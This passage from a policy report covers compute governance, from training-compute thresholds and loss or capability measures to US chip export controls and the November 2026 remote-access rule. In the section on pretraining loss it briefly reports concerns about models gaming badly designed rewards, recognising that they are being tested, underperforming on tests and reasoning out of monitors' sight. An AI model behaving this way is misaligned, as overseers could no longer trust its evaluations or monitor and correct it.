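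The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the House's bill includes the Act and that, according to Bloomberg, Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

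### Public compute grants

Governments can also give researchers access to publicly funded computing, as the US National AI Research Resource, the UK's AI Research Resource and the European Union's EuroHPC do. Garrido-Merchán notes that the BigScience collaboration used a public grant of supercomputer time to train an openly licensed language model. Such grants let academics study large models and check companies' claims about them.

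Public supercomputers are small by industry standards. The UK's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. That is about 0.3 per cent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of that year. It is enough for a great deal of safety research but not for training a frontier model.

A government can give researchers computing power by building its own machines or by paying for them to use commercial clouds. Paying for cloud access is quicker and needs no new institution, though it sends more money to the companies that already dominate the market. Either way, researchers need the skills to use the chips. Sastry and colleagues want subsidised projects to face the same oversight as others.

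Grants can also favour technology that protects people. A government might give chip time to teams that build tools for finding software flaws or detecting disease outbreaks, so that defenders have these tools before attackers can get equivalent ones. This is a sensible use of an advantage in compute, which is temporary because reaching any given level of ability takes less compute each year.

The more ambitious proposals would control the supply for everyone. In one, a government or group of governments would buy most of the world's newest AI chips at market prices for a reserve, then sell or lease them at a pace it chose. For example, it might review the risks every six months and release half of what buyers had ordered, and it could lease the remaining chips for safer work in the meantime. Sastry and colleagues list large drawbacks: the reserve would push up prices, its chips would lose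 value as newer ones came out, and its managers would control the pace of an entire field.

Another proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which countries would share the cost of a large cluster and the benefits of its research. Rivals could increase their contributions as they came to trust one another. Nobody has agreed on how such a body would make decisions.

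### Limits built into hardware

Chips could enforce some rules themselves. One design limits the connections between chips, because training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. Each chip would communicate at full speed with others in a group of approved size, and much more slowly with any chip outside it. A buyer could then run models or do ordinary research but could not easily combine the chips into a giant training cluster. Researchers still have to work out a speed limit that would block large training runs without slowing other work.

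Another design is a digital licence. A small processor on the chip would store a signed certificate that the regulator had to renew periodically. If the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop. A government could then permit exports that it now bans outright, because it could still object to a particular use later.

A third design would require several parties to approve a very large training run, and the chips would start only when each had added its cryptographic signature. Unlocking a nuclear weapon similarly requires more than one authorised person. But the parties would need enough information to judge the run, and the developer would want to keep much of that information secret.

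Sastry and colleagues call these ideas highly speculative. Anything that lets a regulator switch off a chip might let a hacker do so too, and a hospital or power company could depend on that chip. The benefits would have to be very large to justify the risk.

Buyers may also refuse to trust such chips. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, reports that China's internet regulator met with Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over claims that the company's H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that checking location by timing doesn't need a kill switch and that the Chip Security Act doesn't require one. Suspicious buyers may still not distinguish location checks from kill switches.

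Distrust gives other countries another reason to make their own chips, beyond the reach of American rules. But China was working towards independence in chips long before the United States restricted sales in October 2022. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that the later decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China does not appear to have changed this.

### The comparison with uranium

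Governments already control uranium, which is hard to produce and has both peaceful and military uses. Uranium ore is processed into a powder called yellowcake, then sent to enrichment plants, which make fuel for power stations or, with further enrichment, material for bombs. International inspectors keep accounts of the material at each stage. Sastry and colleagues compare uranium production to the path from silicon to chips to trained models. Both processes are slow and expensive and leave signs that inspectors can look for.

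In one respect, chips look easier to control than the dual-use products on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. Each of those products has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some stages of chipmaking have only one.

Most differences between AI chips and uranium make chips harder to control. Uranium is radioactive, so detectors at a port can find it and inspectors can check its composition, but chips emit no such signal. Enriched uranium has few uses, whereas the same AI chips can recommend films, forecast the weather or train a dangerous model. Chips improve so quickly that a limit on their number soon allows far more computing, while a kilogram of uranium is as useful to a bomb-maker today as it was in 1945. People can also rent chips on another continent and use them over the internet, which has no equivalent in uranium enrichment.

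The comparison between chips and uranium is weakest after training. A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium. The valuable product is the model, and anyone who has it can copy it. Stolen model weights already contain the results of the expensive computing, whereas a stolen bomb design is of little use without the fuel. A model fits on a few hard drives, so inspectors could account for every chip in the world and still lose control of it.

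Nuclear controls also took decades and several crises to develop, and some countries still built bombs. Sastry and colleagues are encouraged by the overall record, which includes no case of nuclear terrorism. The record is reasonable evidence that countries can jointly control a dangerous technology, but we can infer little from it about how quickly they could do so for chips.

### Five guardrails

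One of the five guardrails Sastry and colleagues propose for compute governance is that governments should exclude small-scale AI computing and non-AI chips, which protects ordinary users. This exemption has weakened oversight more since 2024, because capable open models now run on personal computers, outside any system that counts data-centre chips.

Governments should also protect privacy, ideally with technology that lets a regulator see only whether a computation followed the rules. Researchers have proposed ways for a chip to log its work securely and for a developer to prove how much compute a training run used, but these methods are not ready for routine inspections.

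The third guardrail limits controls on compute to preventing harms so large that fines or compensation afterwards would be inadequate. Narayanan and Kapoor would object even to some of these controls, because they expect that attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI will fail. Their objection applies more to withholding chips than to requiring reports, since they support transparency requirements for developers.

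Regulators should review their thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year. As models gain more of their ability from inference, regulators who monitor only training runs will miss more of the computing that makes models capable, and cloud providers' records of inference will become more useful.

Finally, the law should limit what regulators may demand and from whom. It should also require public consultation and regular public reports, protect whistleblowers, and provide a right to challenge decisions in court. These safeguards matter most when regulators can refuse or withdraw access to chips, because a developer that loses its compute may go out of business before a court hears its case.

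## Rules triggered by the amount of training compute

A law on advanced AI has to define which models it covers, ideally before anyone knows what they can do. A general-purpose model can't be classified by a single use, but its developer knows roughly how much compute training will take, because it has to reserve and pay for the chips. Lawmakers have therefore adopted training-compute thresholds, measured in FLOP, above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

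### The two lines in force

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and New York's RAISE Act will use the same figure. At the H100 price and speed assumed earlier, a training run at the European threshold costs about $11 million in chip time, and one at the American threshold costs about $110 million.

The hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. This is 3.6 times the European threshold but 36 per cent of the American one. In the EU, its developer would have to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, while in California the model would not count as a frontier model.

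The two laws also describe total training compute differently. The AI Act's explanatory text includes compute used for anything meant to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore have a higher total under the AI Act than under SB 53.

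Europe's threshold is easier to adjust than California's. In Europe, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change its threshold.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter. They argue that crossing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and make its developer study the risks. The safeguards required should normally depend on the results of that study, not on the FLOP count. They would also let a threshold trigger precautionary safeguards, provided that developers can drop them if they turn out unnecessary.

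Training compute works as a first filter because more of it tends to produce a more capable model, and because a developer can estimate it before training. A cloud provider can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Because compute is expensive, a threshold also leaves most small companies out of scope. A developer can cut its training run to stay under the threshold, but it usually gets a weaker model. A model's abilities and number of users are better indicators of risk, but nobody can test the abilities before the model exists or count the users before release.

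Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. In July 2024 no released model met the American threshold of the time, also 10^26, although much smaller models already produced toxic text and memorised private data. Hooker also warns that a vague definition of total FLOP leaves loopholes.

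Much of Hooker's evidence is about small models that outperform large ones. For example, Llama 3 8B scored well above Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon therefore used about five times as much compute, a much smaller gap than the one in parameters, but it still scored lower.

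Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is to serve as a first filter for deciding which models need closer examination. Their reply answers the complaint that compute is a crude measure of risk, because a first filter can tolerate false alarms. It does not address dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody is required to examine further. Evidence since 2024 mostly suggests that the problem of missed models has become worse.

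### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate this algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. If an ability takes C FLOP today, then after t years it takes:

C ÷ 6^t

For the hypothetical model, two years of progress at this rate gives:

(3.6 × 10^25) ÷ 6² = 10^24 FLOP

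In less than nine months, training an equally capable model would take less compute than the European threshold. After two years, it would take only a tenth of the threshold, or about $1.1 million in chip time. The sixfold yearly drop in required compute is an average, so progress on any particular ability could be faster or slower.

Whether lawmakers need to keep lowering a compute threshold depends on its purpose. If they want an early look at abilities nobody has seen before, older abilities can drop out of scope as people learn to cope with them. But to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, they have to lower the threshold as fast as algorithms improve.

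#### Reasoning and uncounted compute

Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI, while the major companies were turning to methods such as reasoning. Epoch AI examined the problem later that year in an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter.

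The essay shows that some FLOP improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, which likely took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. This training, together with more computation when answering, raised the model's score on a test of PhD-level science from 48 to 77 per cent. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition through reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of its base model's pretraining compute. Adding a tenth or a fifth to a model's total FLOP would rarely move it across a threshold.

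These results weaken the case for Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators count only pretraining compute. They knew that later refinements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. But fine-tuning then usually took about 1 per cent of the pretraining compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they had found, so leaving it out hardly changed the total. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025 and could soon exceed pretraining compute. The European and Californian rules handle this change better because they count both pretraining and later training.

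Developers also use compute that the rules leave out. When they distill a larger model into a smaller one, regulators typically count the compute used to train the smaller model but not the larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 used about a quarter as much compute as pretraining it, and President Biden's executive order would not have counted that compute. Reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning, can also take substantial compute to train.

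Even a perfect count of training compute would miss improvements people make after training. For example, Epoch AI notes that Claude Code makes a model a much better programmer by connecting it to tools, with no further training. The essay still supports using thresholds to help choose which models to examine, partly on the grounds that frontier abilities will probably keep appearing where developers use the most compute.

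#### More models above the line

Growing budgets create the opposite problem by pushing more models over a fixed threshold. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many will have passed each level by the end of 2028.

They began with the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 3.4-fold growth in a detailed forecast and the 6.3-fold historical growth in training compute, with the forecast given three times the weight. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90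 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. From the compute assigned to each size range, they calculated how many models could be trained.

| Threshold | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45–148 |

The forecast uses a database of notable models, so it may miss less prominent ones. It may also include models that never reach the European market or that only make images and video, which the AI Act may not cover. But even the low end of the range is more than three times the number of models above the European threshold in April 2025. The AI Office would need many more staff to examine that many models properly.

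Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker similarly proposed a threshold that automatically adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year.

A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but developers would need to know the size of their competitors' training runs, which are often secret. A regulator could solve this by publishing a new figure each year. The harder problem is that the threshold would rise while the compute needed for a given ability fell. A model that needed checks in 2026 could be exempt in 2028 just because someone else had trained a larger one.

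### Frontier models under 10^26 FLOP

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, gave lawmakers a more immediate reason to reconsider the American threshold. On 4 December 2026, he disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

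Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed the same fact that day. The figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not reach it by counting only pretraining. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

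SB 53's incident-reporting rule would not apply if a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP broke into another company's computers, however capable the model was. No part of SB 53 would apply to a company that kept every model under 10^26 FLOP, whatever its revenue. The European threshold would cover both the model and the company.

Anthropic has called for a lower American threshold since June. Its June proposal combined a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a test of company size, either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending (新浪科技, *Anthropic 万字长文*, 2026). It would also let governments block risky models (Constantin, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, 2026).

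David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In October he objected that a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he said the threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

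Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, because most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than ten times the 10^25 threshold and may not have passed it at all. Sacks's point about start-ups is better supported, since Kumar and Manning also expect many more models to pass 10^25. A bill could exempt start-ups by covering only companies that meet both the compute test and a size test. If meeting either test were enough, the law would cover a start-up as soon as it trained a model above the threshold.

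#### Treaties that depend on counting chips

International agreements to limit AI would rely on inspectors finding every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. The forum user backslashN, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), sees the disclosure as very bad news for such agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster that could exploit them. If dangerous models need less compute than Plan A's designers expected, a secret project could use the published methods on an unmonitored cluster.

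A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 90 days on about 26,000 H100s, just over a thousandth of the AI compute that the leading chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. A developer could do it in a year with about 6,400 chips, whose servers would draw roughly eight megawatts before cooling, as much as many ordinary data centres use. Inspectors with a complete register of chips could still find such a site, but finding it from satellite images or electricity records would be much harder.

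In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the disclosure's "most" allows for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, having used more than 10^26. Nesov estimates that Fable 5 could have used 3 × 10^26, and that newer methods might train an equally capable model with about a third of that. If this guess is right, a 10^26 threshold still roughly identifies the most capable models of 2026, but probably would not for long. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's totals include the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train larger models that were then used to train smaller ones.

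### What else a law could measure

The main alternatives differ in who can measure them, how early, and how a developer could manipulate the result.

| Measure | Who can measure it | When | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, with checks against chip and cloud records | Before training, as an estimate | Move work into distillation or other uncounted compute |
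| Pretraining loss | The developer, or auditors with access to the raw model | During pretraining | Make the raw model predict text worse without harming the finished product |
| Capability tests | The developer, government institutes and outside evaluators | Mostly after training | Test with too little compute, or train the model to do badly |
| Combined index | Anyone with the benchmark scores | Mostly after training | Choose favourable benchmarks or settings |
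| Revenue or research spending | Accountants and auditors | Every year | Divide the company or relabel the spending |

#### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before reinforcement learning turns it into an assistant. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. For example, a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

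Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He wants developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor AI better. He expects transformative new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). On OpenAI's own code, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 and an unreleased model scored 0.732.

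Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when a better algorithm makes the raw model more capable, even if the FLOP count does not rise. It can also reveal progress that existing tests miss, and developers can measure loss before they begin reinforcement learning.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it misses what happens after pretraining. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

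| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's measure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A regulator watching only that measure would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

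Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game a limit on loss. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or evaluate the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Each change could make the raw model look worse without weakening the finished product, which is the only version customers use.

Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit would encourage developers to apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of automated training tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Across four models, scores on Anthropic's automated audit, where lower means less misbehaviour, fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because Fable 5.2 was also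 the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

The first objection is the strongest because it rests on large differences between existing models. But Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the objection counts more against using loss alone than against his whole plan.

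Losses are also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the average loss per token. The companies also use different test texts. Anthropic's figure of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 therefore does not show that the model predicts text better than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a figure of 0.761. Auditors could measure the loss per character on one secret text, but they would need access to each raw model and would have to keep the text out of everyone's training data.

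#### Capability tests and combined indices

Capability tests are a more direct measure of what lawmakers care about than FLOP or loss. For example, a law could apply to any model that completes a simulated network attack. But the result depends on how much compute the evaluator allows, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to test less thoroughly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. That work comes from METR, a leading independent evaluator, so a less experienced regulator would probably struggle more.

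An index that combines several tests depends less on any one of them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, so the index reflected progress that pretraining loss largely did not. Kaplan adds that a developer cannot easily lower its model's score without making the product worse or lying to auditors.

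The exact score still depends on which benchmarks and settings are used. Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4 on its version of the index, while *The Epoch Brief* gave it 174. A legal threshold of 175 would therefore cover the model only under Anthropic's version. Anthropic also tested its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones. A regulator would need to specify the benchmarks and settings in advance, then replace tests as models mastered them.

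Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working within the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks that how much of the work of building new models is done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. These measures are harder to reduce to one number in a statute, and most require a finished model.

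#### Company size

Revenue and research spending are easy to audit, but a threshold based on either would miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply. Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the case for a spending test. He writes that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run. A company could therefore use vast amounts of compute while keeping each model below 10^26 FLOP. A law based on total research spending or total research compute would still cover that company.

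## Export controls on AI chips as a test of supply-side control

A training-compute threshold binds only the companies a government can regulate. To slow a developer in another country, a government has to withhold something the developer needs. This works best at a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can restrict everyone downstream. Since October 2022 the United States has used its influence over AI chipmakers to restrict exports, mainly to China, in the largest attempt by any government to control AI through its supply chain.

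The stated aim of the controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, says they restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". But companies use the same chips to train chatbots and recommend videos, so the controls affect commercial developers too.

### How the controls work

BIS defines a controlled chip mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP):

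TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the number of bits keeps the score roughly the same whichever length it uses. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Exporters need a licence to send China a chip that scores 4,800 or more, and BIS normally refuses to grant one. A chip with a lower score can also need a licence if it packs its performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to match a larger one.

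Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, where American law would not normally apply. BIS controls the chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. Every advanced chip factory uses American software and machines, so TSMC has to follow the rule or risk losing access to them. In December 2024, BIS extended its authority over foreign-made goods and added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines (Covington, *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing*, 2024).

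China could still try to make its own chips, so the controls also depend on the countries that sell chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines. Without these controls, a Chinese factory could have replaced many American machines with Japanese ones and bought its lithography machines from ASML. Chinese firms stocked up on the machines they could still get.

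### Redesigned chips and changing rules

Nvidia redesigned its chips each time the limits changed. The table gives approximate figures for five of them.

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | 4.0 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
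| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Open to case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8.0 | Restricted |

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both a high total processing performance (TPP) and a link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second, because training a large model requires chips to exchange data quickly. Nvidia slowed the link and sold the H800, which could calculate as fast as an H100. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on about 2,000 H800s. A year after the original rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) removed the link-speed condition, so a slower link no longer exempted a chip.

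Nvidia then designed the H20, which did less than a sixth as many calculations per second as an H100 but had faster memory. Because inference depends heavily on memory speed, the H20 was poor for training but good for inference. BIS had limited calculations per second, the property that mattered most in 2022, and this limit became less effective as reasoning models made inference more important.

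In its last weeks the Biden administration issued new rules, which Cleary's *BIS further restricts exports of artificial intelligence and advanced chips to China* (2025) summarises. The most ambitious was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Eighteen close partners would have faced few limits. Most other countries would each have had a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s over three years, with more for companies that met security conditions. The rule would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce it.

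Policy on direct sales to China then changed several times. The administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. That summer the administration agreed to grant the licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200.

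BIS set the terms the next month in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). It would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. An exporter had to show that American customers would not wait longer for their orders, and could send China at most half as many units as it had shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

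These terms did not cover Chinese companies' data centres abroad. The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about whether the companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences, but BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered entities worldwide* (2026) explains. A Chinese developer could therefore seek permission to buy H200s for Shanghai, while BIS would normally refuse the same chips to the developer's subsidiary in Malaysia. Yet both the developer and the subsidiary could generally rent faster chips from an independent Malaysian data centre without a licence.

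### Renting abroad and the November 2026 rule

Renting the chips remotely was legal because BIS had long held that it was not an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this view to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS wrote the opinion before anyone was training frontier models in rented data centres.

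TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres and sold the computing to Chinese technology companies. Data centres in Malaysia became a key source of computing for China's leading AI developers, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Parekh (2026) discusses in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*. Parekh argues that most of this was a system the US government had chosen. That is fair for rental, but it does not excuse smuggling chips into China.

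BIS released a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers computing for companies whose ultimate parent is based there. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence.

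The threshold for a significant volume is a combined TPP of 12 million. For H100s this means:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At half their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about three years to train the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model used earlier, so the threshold is low enough to cover any serious attempt at frontier training. Splitting the work between sites does not avoid it because, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the total covers linked data centres, which share resources and balance work between them. Inference is easier to divide, so a Chinese company could serve customers from several small, unconnected data centres, each below the threshold.

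The rule treats Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil as carrying a higher risk that someone will divert chips to China. Sending advanced chips to any of them now requires a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions, so Amazon can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need.

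Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue serving them. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily switch off chips that are already abroad, but a data centre that loses access to the next generation will soon struggle to compete.

Rentals for commercial recommender systems, which select products or posts for people to see, are also exempt because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. But the same chips can also train language models, and a regulator would have to rely on the data centre's reports, or on checks of how customers use the chips, to know that this isn't happening.

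The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad. In 2024 analysts found processors made by TSMC in Huawei's AI chips, although Huawei was barred from using TSMC. Another company had apparently placed the orders, which CSIS later estimated at more than two million processors. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling foundries to presume that any advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip. The new rule allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

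Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals open to challenge. Congress may provide a firmer legal basis. *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), predicts further legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would write control over remote access into the export law.

#### A delayed rule and a quick reaction

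BIS took four years to restrict renting, and its parent, the Commerce Department, seems to have been part of the reason. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule to the end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but Commerce had not, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws.

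The rule came days after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the most influential opponent of tighter controls, resigned over reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He was back in the job by the end of the month, but by then the policy had changed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts that the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian firms on 23 November.

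Nvidia had already begun to limit rentals itself. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company had set its overseas partners a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese business. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping its Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there under licence in the previous quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost about $30,000, that was roughly 80,000 chips.

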